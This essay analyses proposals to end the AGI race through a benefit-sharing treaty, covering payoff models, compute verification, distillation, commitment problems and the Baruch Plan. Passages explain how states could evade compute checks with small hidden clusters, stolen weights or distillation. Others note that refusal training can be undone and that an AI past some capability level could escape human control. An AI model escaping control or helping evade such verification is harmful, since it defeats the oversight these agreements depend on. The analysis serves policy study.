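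If China has a 20% chance of winning, the accept-or-race model implies that it should accept a 1% share even if it sees only a 9% chance that the members will keep their promises. That seems far too low. The figure is low because the model assumes that China would halve the risk of disaster by stopping, and that Chinese leaders care a great deal about reducing that risk. If they thought that stopping would make no difference to the risk, they would need about 47% confidence in the members. With a 30% chance of winning, they would need 76%, which is a lot of trust to place in a US-led group.

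Beijing also doesn't act as though it expects to lose. It has said it wants to lead the world in AI by 2030. Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of Chinese tech company Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

The US government is not offering other states a share of the benefits for not building their own AGI. Its main recent step is a voluntary accord with six AI and chip companies that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development, and in Gan's model of competing companies it does not slow the race.

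### A project of middle powers

Middle powers look like the easiest countries to persuade to take a share, because most have almost no chance of winning the race alone, but they could also build frontier models together. The November 2025 blueprint, which Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative hosts, recommends that they do so without the United States or China. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, is a co-author.

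Abecassis and colleagues argue that a country without its own frontier AI has to choose between dependency and weakness. If it relies on American or Chinese models, the supplier can collect its data, withhold the best capabilities or cut off its access. If it avoids those models, its economy and armed forces fall behind. By this reasoning, the API access that Forethought offers to non-members is a form of dependency. Open models, which anyone can download, only partly solve this, because governments may stop companies from releasing them once they become dangerous enough.

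Under the blueprint, members would share costs, computing power and data, and license the resulting models. Abecassis and colleagues point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from countries other than the United States and China or work in them. This measure is generous because it includes people who were born in Canada or India and now work in California. Computing power is a bigger problem, since the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100s in October 2025, about 7% of the American total. The EU plans to have five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027, but this depends on American companies continuing to sell it chips.

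Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, with costs growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the leading run in 2030 would cost about $38 billion, far below Forethought's $1 trillion. A group of rich countries could afford $38 billion fairly easily but would find it very hard to raise $1 trillion. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that their projections are uncertain and quote outside forecasts that are much higher.

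The plan works against ending the race because it adds a competitor without banning outside training or paying anyone to abstain. In Armstrong and colleagues' first example, a third competitor raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 67%. The blueprint's defence is that a responsible project could encourage others to behave better as they compete for researchers, and could give its members more influence over international rules.

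A joint project by the middle powers might also get its members a better deal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty example suggests that countries win concessions when they could plausibly build the technology themselves. If the middle powers started a credible project and then offered to merge it into an American one, they could ask for voting rights as well as a share of the benefits. But if they failed to get a deal, they would have added another competitor.

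### Why the leader would share at all

The accept-or-race model also gives a rough estimate of how much of the prize the leader could give up and still gain. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning against a single rival. With the earlier numbers, racing is worth 11 to it. If the rival accepts, the leader is certain to win unless there is a disaster, and its payoff is 65 − 90*s*. The leader would therefore gain from any deal that gave away less than 60% of the prize, while the rival, with a 20% chance of winning, would accept 1%.

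The largest share the leader would give up is much smaller if it dismisses the risk of disaster and is almost sure of winning. Assuming no risk of disaster, it would give up at most 7.5% if it put its chance of winning at 95%, and at most 1.5% if it put that chance at 99%. An overconfident leader might therefore refuse to give up even a small share. A more realistic one could give up a far larger share than the draft treaty offers and still benefit, as long as it could be sure that the rival had stopped.

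Forethought lists several other reasons for the United States to share. The first is cost, which matters more if the higher estimate for a training run is right. Abecassis and colleagues say that American companies expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. Those companies could pay for a $38 billion training run without foreign governments, but perhaps not for a $1 trillion one.

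The need for talent may be a better reason. Foreign researchers might become reluctant to help build AGI if they thought it would let the United States dominate their countries. Forethought also expects that some of the best American researchers would be more willing to join an international project than a national one, and to put up with its strict security.

The third reason is the supply of chips. Governments could promise to buy very many of them, which would encourage TSMC and ASML to expand production. In return, the allies could guarantee that the project gets chips first, or even agree that nobody else gets the most advanced ones. They could also refuse to supply countries that were not in good standing. The United States would struggle to get this much cooperation for a project it controlled alone.

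Allies could also pressure the United States. Besides withholding chipmaking machines, they could threaten to sell them to China, bar their citizens from working on American projects, or close their markets to American AI. They might also threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft manufacturer, and to race recklessly or sell the model weights to China. The last threat is hard to believe because it would endanger the allies too. The United States could also stop selling chips to an Airbus for AGI, although the allies have leverage over the chip supply as well. Forethought argues that the threats may not need to be very credible if the allies ask for little and the United States keeps control of most decisions.

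These are mostly reasons to bring allies in as members. China would presumably not supply the project with chipmaking machines or let its best researchers move to America, so the leader would be paying China only for not building its own AGI. Bystanders can offer even less. Forethought favors paying them partly because it thinks this is fairer, but a leader that cared only about its own advantage would have little reason to pay a bystander such as Liberia.

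## Checking that other states have stopped

A state that accepts a share and keeps training in secret can do better than one that keeps its word, because it collects the same share and still has a chance of winning. In the accept-or-race model, a state that gets a 1% share and has 80% confidence in the members has an expected payoff of −28.3 if it keeps its word. If running a secret programme subtracts 5 from its payoff, gives it a 10% chance of winning and leaves the risk of disaster unchanged, the expected payoff from cheating is −23.5, provided nobody finds the programme.

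Whether a state that has agreed not to build its own AGI cheats depends on how likely the project's members are to catch it and how they would respond. If they would only stop its dividend, they would need about a 46% chance of catching it in time to stop it winning in order to deter it. If they would respond by dominating the state, a chance of about 10% would be enough. Losing a 1% dividend is barely a punishment, so most of the deterrent has to come from the trade and the promises about sovereignty that the state would also lose.

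Forethought's draft requires a non-member to have "verifiably" stayed below the training limit but includes no procedure for checking this. The most detailed procedure is in MIRI's draft agreement for a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Inspectors would have to find the AI chips, get states to declare their data centres, confirm that the chips do only permitted work, and visit any site that looks suspicious.

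### Finding the chips

New AI chips are fairly easy to track because their production depends on TSMC, ASML and the three companies that make their fast memory. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a data centre. If that failed, governments could halt production.

Chips that already exist are harder to trace. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Finding where a chip is located is harder than finding who owns it. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that hold about 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites.

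Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. One automated classifier found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but missed all four sites below that. A site with 1,000 H100s uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

These results apply to data centres that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult.

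An H100 chip performs at most 990 trillion operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 10,000 hidden H100s would take eight years to reach Forethought's limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which is probably too slow to be worth the risk. But they would reach 10<sup>26</sup> in under ten months. Inspectors could therefore be fairly confident that a state was keeping to a limit of 10<sup>27</sup>, but much less confident if the limit were 10<sup>26</sup>.

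### Declaring the data centres

MIRI's draft would require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. To stop owners from splitting a large cluster into small ones, the draft counts chips in separate places as one cluster if fast links connect them or they work on the same task.

Declarations make cheating easier to prove, because once a state has listed its sites, any unlisted site is a violation, whatever its chips are doing. Governments could start looking for unlisted sites now by comparing each state's list with sales records. MIRI thinks that large secret state-run facilities probably don't exist yet, but that governments may build some once they see how much AI matters. If so, an early agreement would be much easier to check than a late one.

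Forethought's draft would simplify the accounting, because non-members could not buy frontier chips, so no new ones should arrive from abroad. But China already had the equivalent of 231,000 H100s in October 2025, and it has its own chip factories. In the system Koopmanschap and Barten describe, production stops at any factory where inspectors cannot track the output. A non-member would then have to open both its chip industry and its data centres to foreign inspectors.

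### Confirming what the chips do

Inspectors could check that chips are used only to run approved, finished models (inference), or they could allow training and check that it stays within a limit. Lui (2026) points out in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* that checking a training limit is arguably harder. A halt to training could begin with inference checks alone, but the bargain requires checks on training because non-members are allowed to train models up to the limit.

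One promising method records everything that enters or leaves a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that a verifier store a timestamp and a hash (a short code that changes if the data change) of this traffic. The owner declares its workloads and, if challenged later, must show that they would have produced the recorded traffic. The verifier does not need to trust the owner's chips. But the method only provides evidence of what the cluster did, so inspectors would need other tools to decide whether a declared workload broke the rules.

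Other methods are meant to recognise training from outside. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), software can distinguish training from other work when cloud customers cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise what they are doing. Electricity use is a weaker clue, because a climate simulation can look much like a training run.

Detailed logs might help. Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record every workload and the chip time it used. Dean and Larsen think their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies try to cheat. In a country with 231,000 H100s, a 6% error would be nearly 14,000 chips, which could complete a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training run in about seven months.

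None of these tools is ready for a treaty. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a blog post by David (in Somerville), who is not a specialist, concludes that a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen. MIRI would similarly begin by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. A country promised 1% of the profits may be reluctant to accept such demands.

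### Inspecting on suspicion

Satellite images, sales records and informants will sometimes point to an undeclared site, which someone then has to inspect. Informants may be especially useful. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do frontier AI research, so intelligence agencies could notice if many of them disappeared into a secret programme.

Inspectors already know how to enter a building and count machines, but getting permission is difficult. In MIRI's draft, an Executive Council initially made up of the United States and China approves these inspections, and its proactive decisions need consensus. If approving an inspection counts as a proactive decision, either country could block inspections of its own sites.

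As a non-member, China would not have this veto under Forethought's draft, but it would have a different reason to refuse inspections. The inspectors would presumably answer to a rival AI project, and MIRI concedes that verification could leak sensitive information. An independent inspectorate like the one that checks compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty would be easier to accept. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests that verification could expand what the two countries can cooperate on.

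Inspections, which the MAIM paper also proposes, only help if the members have decided what to do when a state refuses one. Forethought's draft leaves this to a two-thirds vote on whether the state is still in good standing.

### What a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> would allow

Forethought wants non-members to stop training frontier models, but its treaty text only asks them not to train above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP without permission. Even perfect checks would only show that a state had obeyed that limit, and by December 2026 a non-member could obey it and still train frontier models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the treaty's limit.

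The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking computing power. Someone replied, correctly, that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. But they supposed that one of these models, Claude Fable 5, used 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which would still be lawful under Forethought's draft.

A lower limit would cover more of these models. Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that regulation of large developers start at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). MIRI would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

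Two of the plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare also use 10<sup>27</sup>, but combine it with other rules. One, *A Narrow Path*, would require a licence above 10<sup>25</sup> and limit a cluster's speed to 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second. That is about 10,000 H100s at full speed, which is also roughly the smallest site that satellites reliably find. Forethought's draft has no speed limit.

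The draft also has no separate rule for post-training, in which developers improve an already trained model. A state could download an open model, or train one lawfully, and keep improving it in runs that each stay below the limit. MIRI closes much of this loophole by limiting post-training to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, including for models that existed before the agreement.

### How a fixed limit loses force

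*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continues, a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP two years from now will achieve what would take 36 times as much computing today, or 3.6 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. To keep the limit equally strict, the project would have to lower it to 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP after one year and 2.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> after two.

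Lower limits are also harder to check, because a state can reach them with fewer chips. The table below starts with a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today and shows how many H100s a state would need to train an equally capable one in six months, again at 40% of full speed. The last column gives the result if efficiency improves threefold a year, an older estimate that MIRI's draft uses.

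| Years from now | FLOP needed (sixfold a year) | H100s needed (sixfold) | H100s needed (threefold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2,700 | 5,300 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 440 | 1,800 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 74 | 590 |

At either rate, the necessary site becomes too small for satellites to find reliably within a year.

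The later rows may be too pessimistic. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many innovations help large training runs much more than small ones, so a state with 74 chips might not get the full sixfold improvement. A state outside the project might also not know the latest methods. But the bargain lets members continue research into better algorithms, so a leak from the project could suddenly make the limit on outside states much weaker. MIRI would ban such research for this reason.

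On the other hand, progress may have accelerated. OpenAI has published figures on how well its models predict a fixed set of text after the first stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate from these figures, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that the error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs also reduce the error, so this doesn't mean that efficiency is improving seven times faster, but it is a reason not to rely on either of the older rates.

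How much the erosion matters depends on what worries the members. If they mainly want to stay ahead, an outsider that reaches today's frontier in two years may not trouble them, because their own models will have improved too. But if a model above some fixed capability level can escape human control or automate AI research, it is dangerous even if it is far behind the project's own models.

Forethought's draft sensibly lets the project change the limit, but it gives non-members no say. The draft does not list the limit among the major decisions, so the United States could presumably lower it alone with its 52% of the votes. A country that agreed to stay below 10<sup>27</sup> might be barred two years later from training above 10<sup>25</sup>, and so give up far more than it had expected. The treaty could instead set a schedule that lowers the limit by an agreed factor each year unless both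 sides change it. Countries would then at least know when they signed how the limit was due to fall.

The treaty could also limit capability directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on how well a model predicts text, and cross each one only after they have become better at understanding and monitoring AI. A limit like this would not weaken as training became cheaper. But Kaplan notes that this measure does not reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Inspectors would also need access to a state's models to test them, and a cheating state would hide its best one.

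### Stolen weights

A state that steals the project's weights does not need a training run. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, so they could barely run it, and even MIRI's draft would leave a cluster of that size unmonitored. The state would need many more chips to run enough copies to automate AI research, and inspectors might find those.

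Forethought hopes that the benefits of good standing will discourage non-members from stealing the model weights. A non-member that stole them in a cyber attack would lose its status if the members found out, but the members could not get the weights back. This penalty works best against states that value their future payments more than the stolen model, and a state serious enough about AGI to attempt the theft is probably not one of them.

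### Learning from the project's answers

Distillation means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. The developer needs only customer access to the stronger model, not its weights, and every country in good standing has a right to that access under the bargain.

The training can take very little compute. A common rule of thumb is that it takes about six operations (FLOP) per model parameter for each token in the training data. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a word or part of a word. Suppose a state collects a million answers of 10,000 tokens each and uses them to improve a model with 100 billion parameters. The training takes 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of Forethought's limit and below the 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP at which MIRI would start to monitor training. At an illustrative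 price of $20 per million tokens, the answers would cost $200,000.

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026). They are partly right, since distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

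The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Even if it is only one factor, a treaty that gave China access to the project's models would give it better answers to copy than it has now. Copying answers is unlikely to take a state past the project, but it could keep that state close enough to restart the race.

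### How much access to give

The project could make distillation harder by limiting how many questions each customer can ask, hiding the model's reasoning, and closing accounts that seem to be collecting training data. It could also offer only older models. Forethought's draft permits all of this, because it promises access only to models the project chooses to make available. But each restriction also affects hospitals and companies with no interest in building AGI. If access is slow, heavily monitored and a generation behind, a country may do better with a free model it can run itself.

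For a rival like China, money is probably a better offer than access. In the accept-or-race model, access that gave the rival a 5% chance of overtaking the project would be as bad for the leader as giving away another 7.5% of the prize, so the leader would gain by cutting off that access and raising the rival's dividend from 1% to anything below 8.5%. The project could also sell the rival finished products, such as medicines, which reveal little about the AI that helped design them.

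The project could give much more generous access to a bystander that lacks the chips or researchers to use what it copied. The main risk is that the bystander would pass the answers on. A Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in a country with generous access, or buy the answers from someone there. The project would then have to check who its customers really were in about 185 countries, or give all those countries the restricted version.

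## Whether the promised share would be paid

Inspections can show the members that an outsider has stopped, but they can't make the members pay. The outsider gives up its programme soon after it agrees, while most of the dividend arrives only after the project has built AGI and found customers for it. By then the members may be too strong for anyone to hold them to the agreement. A contender's confidence in the members affected its choice between accepting and racing more than the size of its share did, so it matters a great deal whether anything could justify that confidence.

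### Why an honest promise may not be enough

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when fighting is costly and some settlement would leave both sides better off. One of his answers is that no authority stands above states to enforce their agreements, so a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to use its strength later. Applied to the AGI bargain, the problem goes like this:

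1. The outsider stops frontier training, and its researchers and chips gradually lose their value.
2. The members keep building and grow stronger relative to the outsider.
3. Eventually they can break the agreement at little cost to themselves.
4. The outsider foresees this and refuses to stop, even though both sides would have preferred a deal that the members were sure to keep.

A promise to share the benefits could fail even if everyone is honest at the start. In Fearon's model, each side knows the other's intentions and strength perfectly. The weaker state fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, even if it expects no attack.

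Even a generous first payment may not persuade a state to accept a deal if the other side can stop paying later. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year, and each values next year at 90% of this year, so that having all of it forever is worth 10. The weaker state has an even chance of winning a war today and no chance next year. If it waits, it can get at most 1, by receiving everything in dispute for one year, because its rival can take it all back afterwards. A war now is worth 5 minus the losses from fighting, so the weaker state prefers war unless those losses would exceed 4, or 40% of the total value. The same reasoning applies to an outsider to an AGI project, although it can keep its own programme, which is less drastic than going to war.

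The problem gets worse when what a state gives up is also a source of its strength. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some tiny Finnish islands to help defend Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it feared Stalin would use them to press for more, and Fearon thinks this may have contributed to the war that followed. An outsider's AGI programme is a similar asset, because it is the reason the project's members are offering anything. Powell (2006) argues that the commitment problems Fearon describes share a basic mechanism.

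### If the project becomes a world government

Most treaties survive some change in the balance of power because the stronger side still needs other countries, but AGI might end that need. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how the first project to build AGI could end up governing the world in practice. The project's board would decide what principles the AGI follows, and if it kept the final say, it would also control the AGI's successors. A large enough intelligence explosion would then give the project superintelligence, which it might be able to use to automate over 99% of the economy, build an army very quickly and disarm other countries without bloodshed. Nobody could then force the project to hand power back, though it could choose to.

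That would be a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination. The argument assumes that developers can make AI do what they intend, and that the intelligence explosion is fast, long and concentrated in one project. Forethought claims only that the evidence does not rule out such an explosion.

A company is the least likely builder to reach this position, because its own government can take it over first. A single state is harder to stop, but other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until it shared the model weights. Outsiders would find a consortium even harder to stop, since it would have more military power, could include the whole chip supply chain and would face fewer opponents. But it is less likely to become a dictatorship, because the other members could resist if one government turned authoritarian.

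That internal check protects non-members much less. If the United States tried to cheat Germany, Germany would object. But if the founders cancelled the 10% reserved for outsiders and divided it among the remaining owners, each owner's income would rise by a ninth, and no member would have a financial reason to object. A consortium may therefore be a safer world government than a single state but no more likely to pay outsiders.

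Forethought recommends giving outsiders "credible reassurances" about their sovereignty, but doesn't explain what would make the reassurances credible. It is also reluctant to give much formal power to authoritarian countries, presumably including China, whose confidence matters most.

### Who holds the safeguards

A safeguard protects a non-member only if the members cannot remove it at will and it still works after they gain a decisive advantage. It also has to be in place early. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), which is about people bargaining with AI systems, concludes that a commitment is most likely to work if the weaker side secures it before losing its leverage.

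Under Forethought's draft treaty, the founders control every safeguard: the shutdown switches, the pieces of the encrypted weights and the data centres. These safeguards might stop the United States from seizing the project, but they would not stop the founders from acting together against everyone else.

Together, the founders would also have enough votes to strip a country of its good standing or delete the clause that reserves 10% for outsiders. Outsiders could not block either move, even if that 10% carried votes.

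Members could stop paying outsiders without breaking their promise. The draft's interim terms end within five years of AGI, and the draft does not require the definitive terms to include a share for outsiders or give outsiders a part in negotiating them. A country could therefore give up its own programme in return for a share that ends just as it becomes valuable.

### Reputation, treaties and gradual steps

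Governments keep many agreements because they want other countries to sign the next one, but this incentive lasts only while they need those countries. Fearon compares some rivals to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a fight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings cannot get them to cooperate, because the one who was shot would be dead and unable to retaliate.

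Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if the country gained from it. But they think reputation would still have some value, since a country that could simply outgrow its rivals might rather be admired than rule as a tyrant. In a consortium, cheating outsiders might also make the smaller members wonder whether they were next, and their opinion would matter as long as they still had working shutdown switches.

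A treaty makes it clearer when someone has cheated, but somebody still has to impose the penalty. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, any participant could report a serious breach, and UN sanctions would then return automatically unless the Security Council voted to stop them. This removed the need to agree on a punishment after the breach. Iran had reason to fear the sanctions because the countries behind them were much stronger, but in the AGI bargain the weaker side would have to punish the stronger one.

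American law could restrain the United States. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more control over first strikes. But the Trump administration held that it did not need congressional approval for its 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme, so a rival might not find this very reassuring.

The outsider could also close its laboratories in steps, only as the members deliver what they promised. It would control this safeguard itself, but the safeguard, like laboratories kept ready to restart, would lose value as the members pulled ahead and be worth very little by the time they had AGI.

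### Payment in advance, escrow and chips held abroad

The members cannot withhold money they have already paid, and the outsider could spend an advance on things that would keep their value, such as power stations or air defences. But the advance would not help the outsider tell whether the members were honest. Patell and Guest point out that a government that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would gain even more from keeping them calm than an honest one would. Both kinds of government would therefore pay the advance.

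An advance would also let the outsider take the money and resume training. Yearly instalments would limit what either side could lose. But the members would have no reason to keep paying once the outsider was too far behind to threaten them, which is how the payments unravelled in Stafford and Trager's model. Forethought's draft pays outsiders only from profits, so the members would have to fund an advance on top of the cost of building AGI.

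In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds something valuable that the members lose if they break the agreement. If the custodian returns it on a fixed date, the members can wait until then and cheat afterwards. The deposit also has to be worth more to the members than cheating, and a sum that is enormous today could be trivial to a country with AGI. Patell and Guest tentatively suggest historical artefacts, which AI cannot make more plentiful. The members might also take the deposit back by force. A custodian ready to destroy it would make this harder, because the members would have to strike the outsider and the custodian at the same time.

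Chips may be the best deposit, because the members could keep using them remotely while another country had physical control. If 20% of the project's chips were abroad and the host destroyed them, the members would need algorithms 25% more efficient to make up the loss. If algorithms keep becoming six times as efficient each year, that would take about six and a half weeks. Losing half the chips would set the members back between four and five months, and losing 90% about 15 months. A six-week delay would barely punish the members, and the United States would never agree to put 90% of its chips abroad. The outsider could not easily be the host, since it would then have the chips the members wanted to keep from it.

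The project could split the encryption key and give non-members a piece that is required to decrypt each new model. This would let non-members veto the model's use, which the members would resist. Even if the members agreed, they could copy a model after decrypting it once, or use it to build a successor that needed no key.

### AI systems that refuse certain orders

Members might keep their promise even after gaining a decisive advantage if the AI systems that provided the advantage would not help them break it. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that sets out how a model should behave, and train the model to refuse orders to violate that sovereignty. If this worked for every powerful system the members had, they could not use their superintelligence to dominate anyone.

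Nobody knows how to make a model reliably refuse to attack anyone. Users can often get models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with the weights can cheaply undo much of the training behind a refusal. The outsider would also have to confirm that there was no secret model without the restriction. Even a model that refused to attack anyone might invent something that people could use as a weapon, or help to train a successor without the restriction. Patell and Guest consider having each system refuse to build such a successor, but people might then be unable to correct a mistake in the system's goals, which would itself be a serious safety problem.

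Whoever can retrain the models controls this safeguard, and under Forethought's draft that is the project. Forethought's example of a limit on the AI's principles is that the AI should not be loyal to any single country or person. An AI loyal to all nine founders could meet that limit and still help them cheat an outsider.

Simpler restrictions on weapons might be easier to check. Patell and Guest imagine a missile that disables itself when it enters a particular country's airspace. That restriction depends only on the missile's location, whereas limiting a weapon to self-defence depends on determining whether someone has really attacked. But an outsider would still worry about weapons without the restriction.

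### How decisive the advantage would be

None of these safeguards would reliably make the members keep their promise if they had a complete advantage, but they might never have one. Patell and Guest point out that dominating a nuclear-armed country requires preventing it from doing unacceptable damage in return, which might not be possible even with powerful AI. The advantage might also be temporary. Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint is very difficult if everyone is certain that the United States will gain powerful new capabilities alone, but more feasible under realistic uncertainty. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* gives a more pessimistic estimate, a chance above 50% that a country which develops superintelligence alone will then gain a decisive advantage.

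The difference matters a lot for the strong contender in the accept-or-race model, which has a 50% chance of winning the race and must be about 87% confident that the members will keep their word to accept a 1% share. Suppose it is 95% sure they would do so without a decisive advantage. If it thinks they have a 20% chance of gaining one, it needs to be only 56% confident that they would still keep their word afterwards. If it thinks they have a 50% chance, it needs to be 79% confident.

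Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race, including that superintelligence would give it a decisive military advantage, also imply that racing is extremely dangerous. A government that accepts those assumptions has good reason to want a deal, but also the most reason to doubt that the winner would honor it.

Nuclear weapons would protect China's sovereignty better than its share of the benefits. China could credibly threaten nuclear retaliation if the project's members tried to conquer it, but nobody would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a missed payment. Most outsiders could not make either threat.

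### The Baruch Plan

States faced a similar problem in June 1946, when Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Only the United States had atomic bombs at the time. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that threatened world security, and it alone could do research on atomic explosives. Countries would give up national weapons programmes but could still do peaceful research under licence. They could also lease "denatured" nuclear material, which many people thought would be useless for bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that no such material was technically possible.

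Baruch wanted swift punishment for violators, with no veto to protect them. The United States would wait until an adequate system of control was working before it stopped making bombs and disposed of the ones it had. Baruch said in his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), that a country giving up a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it". The Soviet Union could have asked for the same reassurance before giving up its own programme.

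Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, would oversee the system. Each side wanted the other to take the greater risk first.

Zaidi and Dafoe describe a "hidden U.S. veto" in Baruch's timetable. It began with a survey of Soviet resources, so the United States could learn what it wanted and then withdraw after giving up very little. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. An outsider that opened its data centres to an AGI project's inspectors would be in much the same position as the Soviet Union.

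The dispute over the veto probably mattered less than Baruch thought. As Wallace pointed out, if a country broke the treaty, the others could still act against it, and even go to war, whatever the Security Council's rules. But the veto did protect the Soviet Union from a hostile majority. At the end of December the commission approved Baruch's proposals ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. A non-member of Forethought's project would have no such protection.

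The Baruch Plan offered outsiders more in one respect. The authority would have spread its plants around the world. In the American report on which Baruch based the plan, the aim of this was to leave countries with a balance of facilities if the system collapsed. Forethought's draft spreads data centres only among the founders.

This failure does not show that no such bargain can work, because nobody found out whether a government that really wanted an agreement would have accepted better safeguards. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. Washington also wanted the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe, according to OSTI's *International Control*, an American government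 history. Zaidi and Dafoe think that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

The negotiations show how hard it is to arrange the steps so that neither side is vulnerable along the way. The problem could be worse with AGI. Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and retaliate, more of them add little, so a latecomer could eventually feel safe. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more advanced AI stops being useful. But they also think the great powers' interests were more directly opposed in 1946 than they are today, which is a reason for slightly more hope.

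### Would the winner pay because it was cheap?

The members might pay because they could easily afford to. Suppose the project distributed $100 trillion a year, roughly the size of today's world economy. The reserved 10% would give people outside the founding countries about $1,350 each on average, and the other owners would still have $90 trillion. Even a fairly selfish government might give up the 10% to avoid the resentment of most of the world.

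This is a good reason to expect some generosity, even if outsiders have no power. But it gives them no way to respond if the money stops. Governments sometimes skip even small payments. In 2024, 50 of the IAEA's members skipped their payments to its fund for technical help, though some may have been too poor to pay.

The winner would also have to stay willing to pay through many changes of leadership. If there were a 5% chance each year that a new government would permanently end the payments, they would have only a 36% chance of lasting 20 years.

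Competition among the members could make this worse. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* finds that what AI systems voluntarily leave to people can shrink if the systems that keep more for themselves grow faster. The same could happen among states. If two members reinvested everything they kept, and one gave away 1% of its resources each year while the other gave nothing, the first would have about 10% less than the other after ten years. If it gave away 10% each year, it would have about 65% less.

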